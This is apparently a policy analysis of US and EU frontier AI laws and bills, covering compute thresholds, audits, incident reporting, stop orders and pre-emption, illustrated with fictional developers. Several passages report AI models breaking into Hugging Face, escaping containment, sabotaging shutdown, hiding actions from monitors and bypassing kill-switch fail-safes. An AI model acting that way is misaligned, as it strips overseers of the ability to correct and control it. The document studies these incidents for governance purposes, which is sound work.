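| EU | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | No duties as a model provider | Exempt if the model is only for research |
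| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Basic duties | Unclear; basic duties at most | Basic duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |

Quillon has trained a model nearly as large as Fernhill's, yet no American law or bill in the table would make it hire an auditor. The state measures don't consider spending, and the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both a spending test and a revenue test. Quillon's revenue is too low. Safe Superintelligence is a real example of a company with plenty of money to spend and no sales. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion for it in 2024, when it had no product. Anthropic's framework covers Quillon because high spending alone is enough. Congress could do the same by dropping the revenue test for the large tier.

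The Illinois and California rules cover Wexcombe unintentionally, because they count gross revenue from any source, and tuition and hospital fees put the university in the same tier as Fernhill. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A public university might also fall outside the Illinois rules, because their definition of a "person" refers to nongovernmental organisations.

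Whether the rules cover Harrow depends on how each text defines a developer. Its adapted model counts as a frontier model under all the American texts, because the computing total includes the original training run. But the New York State Senate (2026) text covers only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and Harrow used less than a thousandth of it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the same definition for California. The Illinois General Assembly's text and the FRONTIER Act leave out this limit based on the developer's own use. Harrow could still argue that it trained nothing on that scale, and a court might well agree. If Harrow lost, its hospital revenue would make it a large frontier developer in Illinois, and it would need an audit every year. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025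 set a clearer test, under which a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power.

### Why a fixed computing line misses capable models

According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI models, was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Mythos, whose hacking skills had alarmed the White House in April, was not among the three. Either it used less computing power or outsiders had no good estimate of how much it used, and both possibilities are problems for a law that relies on that figure.

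More models will cross the computing-power threshold as developers spend more. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods also let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

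Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, a developer could produce the same skill with 10²⁶ operations after 16 months and 5 × 10²⁵ after two years. The law would cover only the first model. These times are only illustrative, because hacking skill may not improve at the same rate as text prediction. The laws also don't count the computing power a model uses when it answers, although a model with more time to reason can often solve harder problems.

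A capable small model can fall outside the rules even when its developer is covered. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. If Fernhill trains a specialised hacking model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, its framework does not have to cover that model. The same would be true of OpenAI's o1-mini, the example Ball and Ramakrishnan use. Selecting companies by their spending therefore solves the problem only if their duties also extend to their smaller models.

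When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Legislators have tried to address this in several ways. An early version of New York's bill included models distilled from larger ones if the computing cost at least $5 million, but developers could have avoided that rule by using a technique other than distillation. Michigan's bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

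The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. They would have to consider gains in training efficiency, even though such gains are often a reason to lower a computing threshold. Raising the threshold would help if hundreds of harmless models crossed 10²⁶ operations, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that fell below it.

The EU's approach handles this better because the AI Office can designate a smaller model. Anthropic also says a capability threshold may eventually make sense. The power to designate models gives officials some of the discretion that critics feared after the June restrictions, so an American version should specify which test results justify a designation and let the developer appeal.

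### Models that stay inside the company

Fernhill might use version 5 for months before selling it. During that time the model could have staff passwords and access to the company's code. A law that applied only from release would not cover those months.

The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and developers need not publish a report on a new model until then. But ML Strategies notes that California's and New York's laws also apply to models that a developer uses only internally. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California's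 bill originally made these assessments public, but legislators amended it to keep them confidential, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Anthropic's framework would include in the public risk report any internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones the company sells. In the EU, the duties apply to models that a company places on the market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company.

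A quarterly summary would have been little use during the break-in at Hugging Face, which was over within days. Incident reports arrive sooner, but in Illinois and New York a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition and gives the developer 72 hours to report. It doesn't define "loss of control", so a company might still argue that agents that broke out during a hacking test had never left its control.

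Requiring reports puts little burden on research, but requiring approval would put much more, because a laboratory runs many experiments that come to nothing, and officials would have to read about all of them to find the few that matter. Legislators could reserve the stricter duties for events such as giving a new model access to the company's own code or letting it run for days without supervision.

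Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that AI systems are already automating AI research, and that this could amplify the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Its framework would therefore require developers to test for automated AI research. The state laws have no such category, so a model would not count as a catastrophic risk solely because it designed a much more capable successor.

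Some Democrats want to go much further. Crowell & Moring report that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to block models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would instead require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement".

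A ban on AI self-improvement could also cover ordinary coding assistants, which already help engineers train models. Auditors can more easily check how much control humans keep. Suppose a company's model, Fernhill 4, writes code for Fernhill 5. If an engineer reviews each change, the company has records of who approved what. If Fernhill 4 chooses the experiments, runs them and changes the training method overnight, an auditor can find out that nobody reviewed those steps. Congress could require companies to report when they remove human review, without defining self-improvement.

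### Catastrophes and everyday harms

The Illinois and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. It is the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes by the model, or loss of control over it. These definitions would exclude a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations and a hiring tool that wrongly rejected 200,000 applicants.

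The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes a single death, serious harm to property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. CSIS notes that under the Code of Practice, a developer has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report harm to someone's rights.

Civil-rights groups focus on people whom algorithms have already harmed. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on his behalf. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024. The bill would cover algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It would require tests for discrimination before and after deployment, with independent auditors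 involved.

The case for this breadth is practical as well as moral. Auditors can measure a gap in approval rates between two groups far more easily than the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Victims of such a gap also need the law's help to discover the harm, and a law limited to the dangers that AI companies emphasise would not provide that help.

Safety groups and some developers want a shorter list. Anthropic chose risks that are plausible in the near term and whose harm would be severe and hard to reverse. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the federal government exclusive authority only over national security risks, meaning cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It would leave states free to legislate on everything else.

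A short list is also easier to enforce. An agency that supervises five or six laboratories can hire specialists in a few dangers and visit each one often. New York City's record with its hiring law shows how much harder it is to police a large and shifting group of employers. This is a good reason to have different agencies supervise laboratories and employers, but it doesn't make discrimination less important.

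If Congress only added discrimination to the harms in the FRONTIER Act, Fernhill would have to test version 4 for bias, but the makers of face-recognition and hiring software would have no new duties, because their systems fall far below the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. To cover them, a law has to apply to how a system is used, whatever the size of the model. Such a law could still give frontier developers one duty, to share the results of their own bias tests with hospitals and employers, since these customers can't easily repeat the tests.

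Job losses need a different remedy, because an auditor might find nothing wrong with a model that replaces workers by doing their jobs well. Crowell & Moring reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. Audits are more useful where employers use AI to monitor workers or decide whom to dismiss, because the auditor can check both the data and the decisions.

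Both camps could therefore get what they want from separate laws, as long as the narrow law does not displace the broad one. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would leave general laws and rules on the use of AI in force. Civil-rights groups still have reason to worry about Congress passing a frontier law first, because that might satisfy legislators who only wanted to do something about AI and leave fewer votes for Markey's bill.

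## Who could halt a model, and on what proof?

Officials will sometimes have to decide whether to allow a model while experts still disagree about its safety. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the model is safe enough before releasing it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the public doesn't get the model. Under a stop order, the government must show that the model is dangerous, so the release goes ahead unless it can. The burden of proof would often decide the outcome, because nobody can yet prove much about how safe a frontier model is.

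The standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be, also matters. Suppose officials think a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. They would have to license it if the law required only that it be more likely safe than not, but they could halt it if a stop order required only a credible risk. A licensing rule that sounds strict could therefore allow a model that officials could halt under a broad stopping power.

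One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. If the government has to prove danger instead, it needs compulsory tests, audits or incident reports to get that evidence. The objection to putting the burden on developers is that a company can't prove that a model has no dangers, and an official who never has to prove anything can easily hold back a company he dislikes.

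A 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request and to take part in Department of Energy tests before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Deployment would not depend on achieving a particular result in those tests.

### The federal proposals

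In September 2026 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would give developers a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish which precautions would count as reasonable.

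Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that the government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power officials would have, and no text of the bill was public. It matters a good deal whether officials could block a release first and defend the decision in court afterwards, or would have to persuade a judge while the model was already on sale.

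Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closer to a licence. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers met them. If developers needed a clean audit to release a model, auditors could in effect block its release.

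It is unclear whether Cantwell intends this. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* describes her standards as enforceable, but *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes her reliance on NIST because companies can usually ignore NIST's guidance. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and could chair it from January, so she may be able to settle the question.

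Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, these incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own parameters. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count.

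It is easier to prove that an incident has happened than that one will, but this trigger is of little use against a model that has so far only alarmed its testers. The bill also applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology in question. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, which earns nothing. The bill might therefore not cover most of the incident that prompted it, unless a court counted a developer's whole family of models as one technology.

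Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their bipartisan SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Harms well short of a catastrophe could count as "serious", but "immediate" is harder to satisfy because a model might show warning signs for months before anyone could say when it would do harm.

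The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The model would stay suspended in the meantime.

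### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describe how the government could halt a model:

1. An outside evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, finds an imminent risk and reports it within 72 hours.
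2. The department determines that the model could foreseeably and imminently kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
3. The department asks a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC, to suspend the model.

The thresholds describe a risk, so the government would not have to wait for 50 casualties. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the draft, writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not trigger anything. That seems too strong, since Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The draft would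 also let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally, which Mowshowitz calls a big improvement.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, thinks a stop order would still be far too hard to get. He sums up Anthropic's position as "one agency, one court, and only once the threat is imminent". The commerce secretary would personally have to approve a detailed case explaining how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The judge would consider the case from scratch, without deferring to the department's expertise. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again.

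His best example is a credible 10 per cent chance that a model will cause human extinction next year. The draft applies to "present or impending" risks, and he can't tell whether this one would qualify. The FRONTIER Act defines imminent risk in the same words, so it has the same problem. Its provisional orders also last 45 days and its final orders 90, so the expiry date is a weak reason to prefer it.

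Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's order binds the developer immediately, while under Anthropic's draft the government must win in court before it can halt a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds | Duration | Appeal | Top penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Federal officials; the courts' role is unsettled | A model judged unsafe | Unclear | Federal court | Unclear |
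| Cantwell's framework | Auditors check; who could block a release is unclear | Failure to meet federal standards | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident that has already happened | Must be proportionate to the incident | Request to Homeland Security | $20 million a day |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Unclear | "Serious and immediate danger" | Unclear | Promised, details unclear | Civil penalties, amount unclear |
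| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days provisional, 90 days final, renewable | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington | $10 million per violation per day; criminal charges if wilful |
| Anthropic's draft | One federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophic risk that nothing milder would prevent | 45 days, renewable | Unclear | Unclear |

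Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that the judge must also weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer and others, while the draft lists nothing to weigh on the other side. This weighing is less one-sided than it sounds, because the judge does it only after finding an imminent catastrophe. Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder than it is today for a court to stop a dangerous model, and this broader complaint is more difficult to answer. Eight states are already suing OpenAI and, according to a post Mowshowitz quotes, want a court to bar further tests of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

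Cimino's defence is that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard it against abuse. He says courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse after its treatment in June, and Wiblin concedes that officials hostile to the company could use broad discretion to extract political favours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable". He adds that an emergency shutdown power is among the easiest powers for a president to misuse.

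Commercial interest may also explain some of the limits. But Anthropic had listed a requirement to go to court among its possible restraints before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, so the idea predates that dispute. The company also objected to giving the department an "ongoing injunction power" in the Senate talks, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

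Cimino compares the procedure with emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that those dangers are ordinary and that losing control of an advanced AI might be permanent. He also points out that under the workplace safety law, a judge can order a temporary halt before the employer knows about the case. The comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than the one Anthropic's critics describe. Anthropic could answer much of their criticism by adding an equally quick temporary order to its bill.

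The draft also gives less protection against a hostile administration than Anthropic might hope. It bars other federal agencies from suspending models, but Cimino says it does not replace export controls or other national security powers. A reckless official who expected to lose in court under the new law could avoid its limits by trying export controls again, so the limits would mostly restrain careful officials.

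Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same Washington court. A judge could then hear about a danger even if the commerce secretary ignored it, whether out of friendship with the developer or for any other reason. Some attorneys general might sue for publicity, but they would still have to convince the judge.

### A disputed warning two weeks before release

Fernhill, a fictional developer, plans to launch its Fernhill 5 model in two weeks. Calder, its outside evaluator, gets the model to write malicious software that could spread between hospitals. Calder estimates a 20 per cent chance that someone will use it for a $2 billion attack. Fernhill's engineers estimate the chance at 0.5 per cent because, they say, most hospitals have already fixed the flaw the software exploits. The remaining hospitals could fix it within 45 days. Each day the launch is delayed would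 cost Fernhill $2 million.

If Fernhill needs a licence for the model, officials can ask for more tests and let the launch date pass without deciding who is right. If they wait until every hospital is safe, Fernhill loses up to $90 million. If Calder was wrong, most of that money is wasted, and an agency with no deadline could waste more.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Calder refers the matter within 72 hours if it considers the risk imminent. If the commerce secretary issues a provisional order on day 10, it expires on day 55, by which time the hospitals are safe. A 20 per cent chance of a $2 billion attack might well be enough for a preliminary determination. Fernhill can demand a hearing, but version 5 stays off the market while Fernhill contests the order. If the secretary does nothing, the launch goes ahead on day 14.

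Under Anthropic's draft, the secretary files a case on day 10 instead. Fernhill offers to let only vetted security firms use the model's hacking skills, and the government must show why that isn't enough. This could produce the best result, since other customers would get the model on time. But if the judge can't decide between Calder's 20 per cent and Fernhill's 0.5 per cent, the government loses. If the judge takes ten days, the ruling comes on day 20, six days after version 5 goes on sale.

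A delay costing $90 million is worth it if the chance of a $2 billion attack is above 4.5 per cent, assuming the delay prevents the attack. Calder's estimate is well above that and Fernhill's is well below. A judge who required proof that the attack was more likely than not would not halt the model even if Calder's figure were exactly right. For very large harms, a law should therefore require good evidence of a substantial risk, as the FRONTIER Act's definition roughly does, rather than proof that the harm will probably happen.

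Congress could also allow a quick halt that only a judge could extend. If filing a case automatically froze the release for ten days, Fernhill 5 would launch six days late, at a cost of $12 million, unless the judge extended the freeze. A hostile official could abuse this by filing one weak case after another, so the law should allow a second freeze only on new evidence.

### Fines and the revenue of the largest developers

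Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $400 billion in 2025, or $1.1 billion a day. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which Alphabet takes in in less than a minute and a half. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* gives the Kill Switch Act's ordinary penalty as $2 million a day, about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's daily revenue. Even the $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order is under 2 per cent.

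The same penalties could ruin a smaller developer. Fernhill earns about $11 million a day, so the $20 million penalty is almost twice its daily income. A company that only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier might earn less than $5 million a day, while that law's fine for a single violation is $10 million a day.

Fines proportional to revenue avoid this problem. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would be $12 billion for Alphabet and $120 million for Fernhill. At $10 million a day, Alphabet's fines would take more than three years to reach $12 billion.

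A company deciding whether to obey a suspension compares the fine with what the suspended model would bring in, rather than with its total revenue. Fernhill 5 would add $2 million a day, so no sensible manager would pay $10 million a day to keep selling it. A model bringing in more than $7.3 billion a year could outearn even the penalty of $20 million a day. But few executives would risk prison to keep selling one that profitable, and the FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties for wilful violations may deter the largest companies more than its fines. Fines matter more for breaches that managers can present as oversights, such as a skipped test or a late report.

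### Shutting down a model that people rely on

A developer can obey a shutdown order only if it has kept the means to do so. The Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, reduce the model's computing power and disable particular skills. They might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Homeland Security inspectors could check that a company had complied, but the department would have no direct means of shutting down a model.

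A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic showed in June when it switched off two models within hours. Protecting customers from the effects is harder. If hospitals use Fernhill 5 to decide which patients to see first, a sudden shutdown could hurt people. Version 4 could take over only if Fernhill had kept it running and the hospitals had tested it. An order that disabled the model's hacking skills but left the triage service running would do less harm, so the bill is right to let officials start with milder measures.

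The model itself might also interfere with a shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes until someone intervened by hand. Auditors should therefore watch the company carry out a real shutdown, including of agents in the middle of a task, instead of accepting a written plan.

None of this works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that run a model as a service, so it might not cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

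The burden of proof should depend on whether the company can withdraw the model after release. If it can, a mistaken release does damage only until someone notices, and the government can reasonably be asked to prove the danger. If the company is about to publish a frontier model's parameters, a mistaken release is permanent, while a mistaken delay lasts some weeks. In that case, the developer should first have to show that the model would not seriously help someone planning mass harm once others had altered it and removed its filters.

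## Should a federal law replace state rules?

Congress has passed none of the bills that would require audits or let officials halt a model, partly because of disagreement over whether federal law should displace state law, which is called pre-emption. A federal law could set a ceiling, which would stop states from demanding more of developers than Congress does, or a floor, which would let stricter state rules stand.

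### Why audits became a bargaining chip

Republicans first sought pre-emption without offering federal rules in return. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

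Congress has that authority, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, concluded in February 2026 that any law would have to be bipartisan (MeriTalk's *Obernolte*). Supporters of pre-emption therefore had to offer Democrats something, and federal audits and incident reports were an obvious choice. Large AI companies can afford an annual audit and worry more about fifty legislatures that can each change the rules every year.

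Many advocates reject the exchange because a weak federal law could protect the public less than no federal law. If Congress required an audit every two years and barred states from requiring more, Fernhill would face half as many audits as Illinois will require. Public Citizen asked in 2025 for national protections "as a regulatory floor", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

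### The June draft

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking capabilities had motivated her. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

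The trade groups BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation criticised its pre-emption clause, Hendrix reports. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake". In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to get other state measures struck down in court.

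### The July bill

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its writers split it up (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced on 23 July.

The bill would require large developers to undergo an annual outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, with rules on fees and conflicts of interest that closely resemble those in Illinois. Very large developers, such as Fernhill, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. These verifiers would judge whether the company's safety measures are good enough, so Fernhill couldn't pass just by writing a vague framework and following it.

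The second check would work as follows, according to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the department and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will carry out any recommended corrections.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the department its response, including the verifier's opinion.

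Federal officials could see the full report on request, a right that Illinois officials don't clearly have. But under the bill, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that predicts enormous benefits could justify a large risk. The bill also sets no fine for failing to carry out a recommended correction, although the department's regulations could require some corrections.

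Developers would have to report critical incidents to the department within 72 hours, and tell the police within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring could count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and could sue developers for violations, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would suspend theirs.

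Companies would gain some protection from another order like the one that shut down Anthropic's models in June. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act, and a company could sue over any other restriction imposed on those grounds. Officials who gave a different reason, such as espionage, might still be able to use export controls.

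Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, welcomed "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the pre-emption of state rules and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

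### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. A state could argue that its existing law isn't "new", but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which makes that argument harder to win.

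The July text's clause is narrower than the June draft's ban, but it has no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass another law to give states their powers back. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised the bill at a panel on 1 December for a three-year ban, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but that limit was in the June draft.

The wording creates two gaps that the bill's supporters have good reason to close. The federal duties apply only to developers of models above the computing threshold, but the ban on state rules protects developers of any AI model. If a small company trained a specialised hacking model below the threshold, states couldn't require an audit even though federal law wouldn't require one. States also couldn't require official approval before release on the grounds of catastrophic risk, although the Act provides no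 federal approval instead.

The second gap is in the timetable. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks, because section 9(b) has no delayed start. But developers would have until March 2028 to publish the federal version and hire an auditor. Licensed verifiers would come later still, because very large developers get a year after the department licenses the first one that can take on work, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence.

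### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the Act that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. It would override only state laws that protect people less than the Act does. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. By early December she had not released the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. In February he had said that the federal government "needs to go first and define where the lanes are", which is hard to reconcile with letting states add stricter rules.

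The effect of a federal floor depends on who decides whether a state law is more protective, and how they decide. The Illinois audit covers the safety framework and some disclosure duties, while the annual audit in the July federal bill covers only the framework. But the federal bill gives officials better access to the findings. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might strike down the Illinois law, including its wider audit. Comparing them clause by clause would keep the stricter rule on each point, though Fernhill would then have to follow parts of both. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring a clause-by-clause comparison and naming who makes it.

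### The trade groups' case and the $600 billion estimate

The trade group CCIA has become a leading advocate of a single rulebook after several defeats in the states. In May 2026, for example, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, says companies want consistent rules in all 50 states, not pre-emption "for its own sake". He argues that differing definitions and duties cost small businesses most, and could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

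In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. "Savings" is therefore a misleading word for most of the total.

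The forecast assumes that state laws slow adoption, that pre-emption would speed it up, that faster adoption would make businesses more productive, and that the government would tax the gains. Federal revenue is usually about 17 per cent of US economic output. At that rate, $561 billion in tax implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output over the period. If pre-emption had only half the assumed effect on output, the extra revenue would be about $280 billion lower. The assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own, and no independent estimate supports the total.

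Even if the estimate were right, it would be a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act's effects, because it covers state AI laws in general. Section 9(b) would remove only state rules for developers on catastrophic risk. A bank deciding whether to use AI for loans cares more about state laws on discrimination and privacy, which the Act would largely leave in place. A full estimate would also have to subtract the cost of any harm the displaced laws would have prevented.

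### Do the state laws conflict?

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These totals cover every kind of AI law, so they may overstate how hard the patchwork of state rules is for frontier developers to manage. The main question for those developers is whether obeying one of the three frontier laws would mean breaking another.

| Subject | How the laws differ | Can a developer obey all three? |
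|---|---|---|
| Audits | Illinois requires one a year from 2028; California and New York require none | Yes, by commissioning the Illinois audit |
| Incident deadlines | California usually allows 15 days; New York allows 72 hours | Yes, by meeting the shortest deadline |
| Who is covered | New York exempts university research; Illinois may cover companies that adapt another developer's model | Yes, though a developer may have duties in only some states |
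| Where reports go | Each state has its own authorities | Yes, by filing more than once |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois | Yes; the fines don't change what a developer must do |

None of these differences is a conflict in that sense. Schruers's best example of a real conflict is from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do it. The FRONTIER Act would not solve that problem, because it expressly preserves state laws that protect children.

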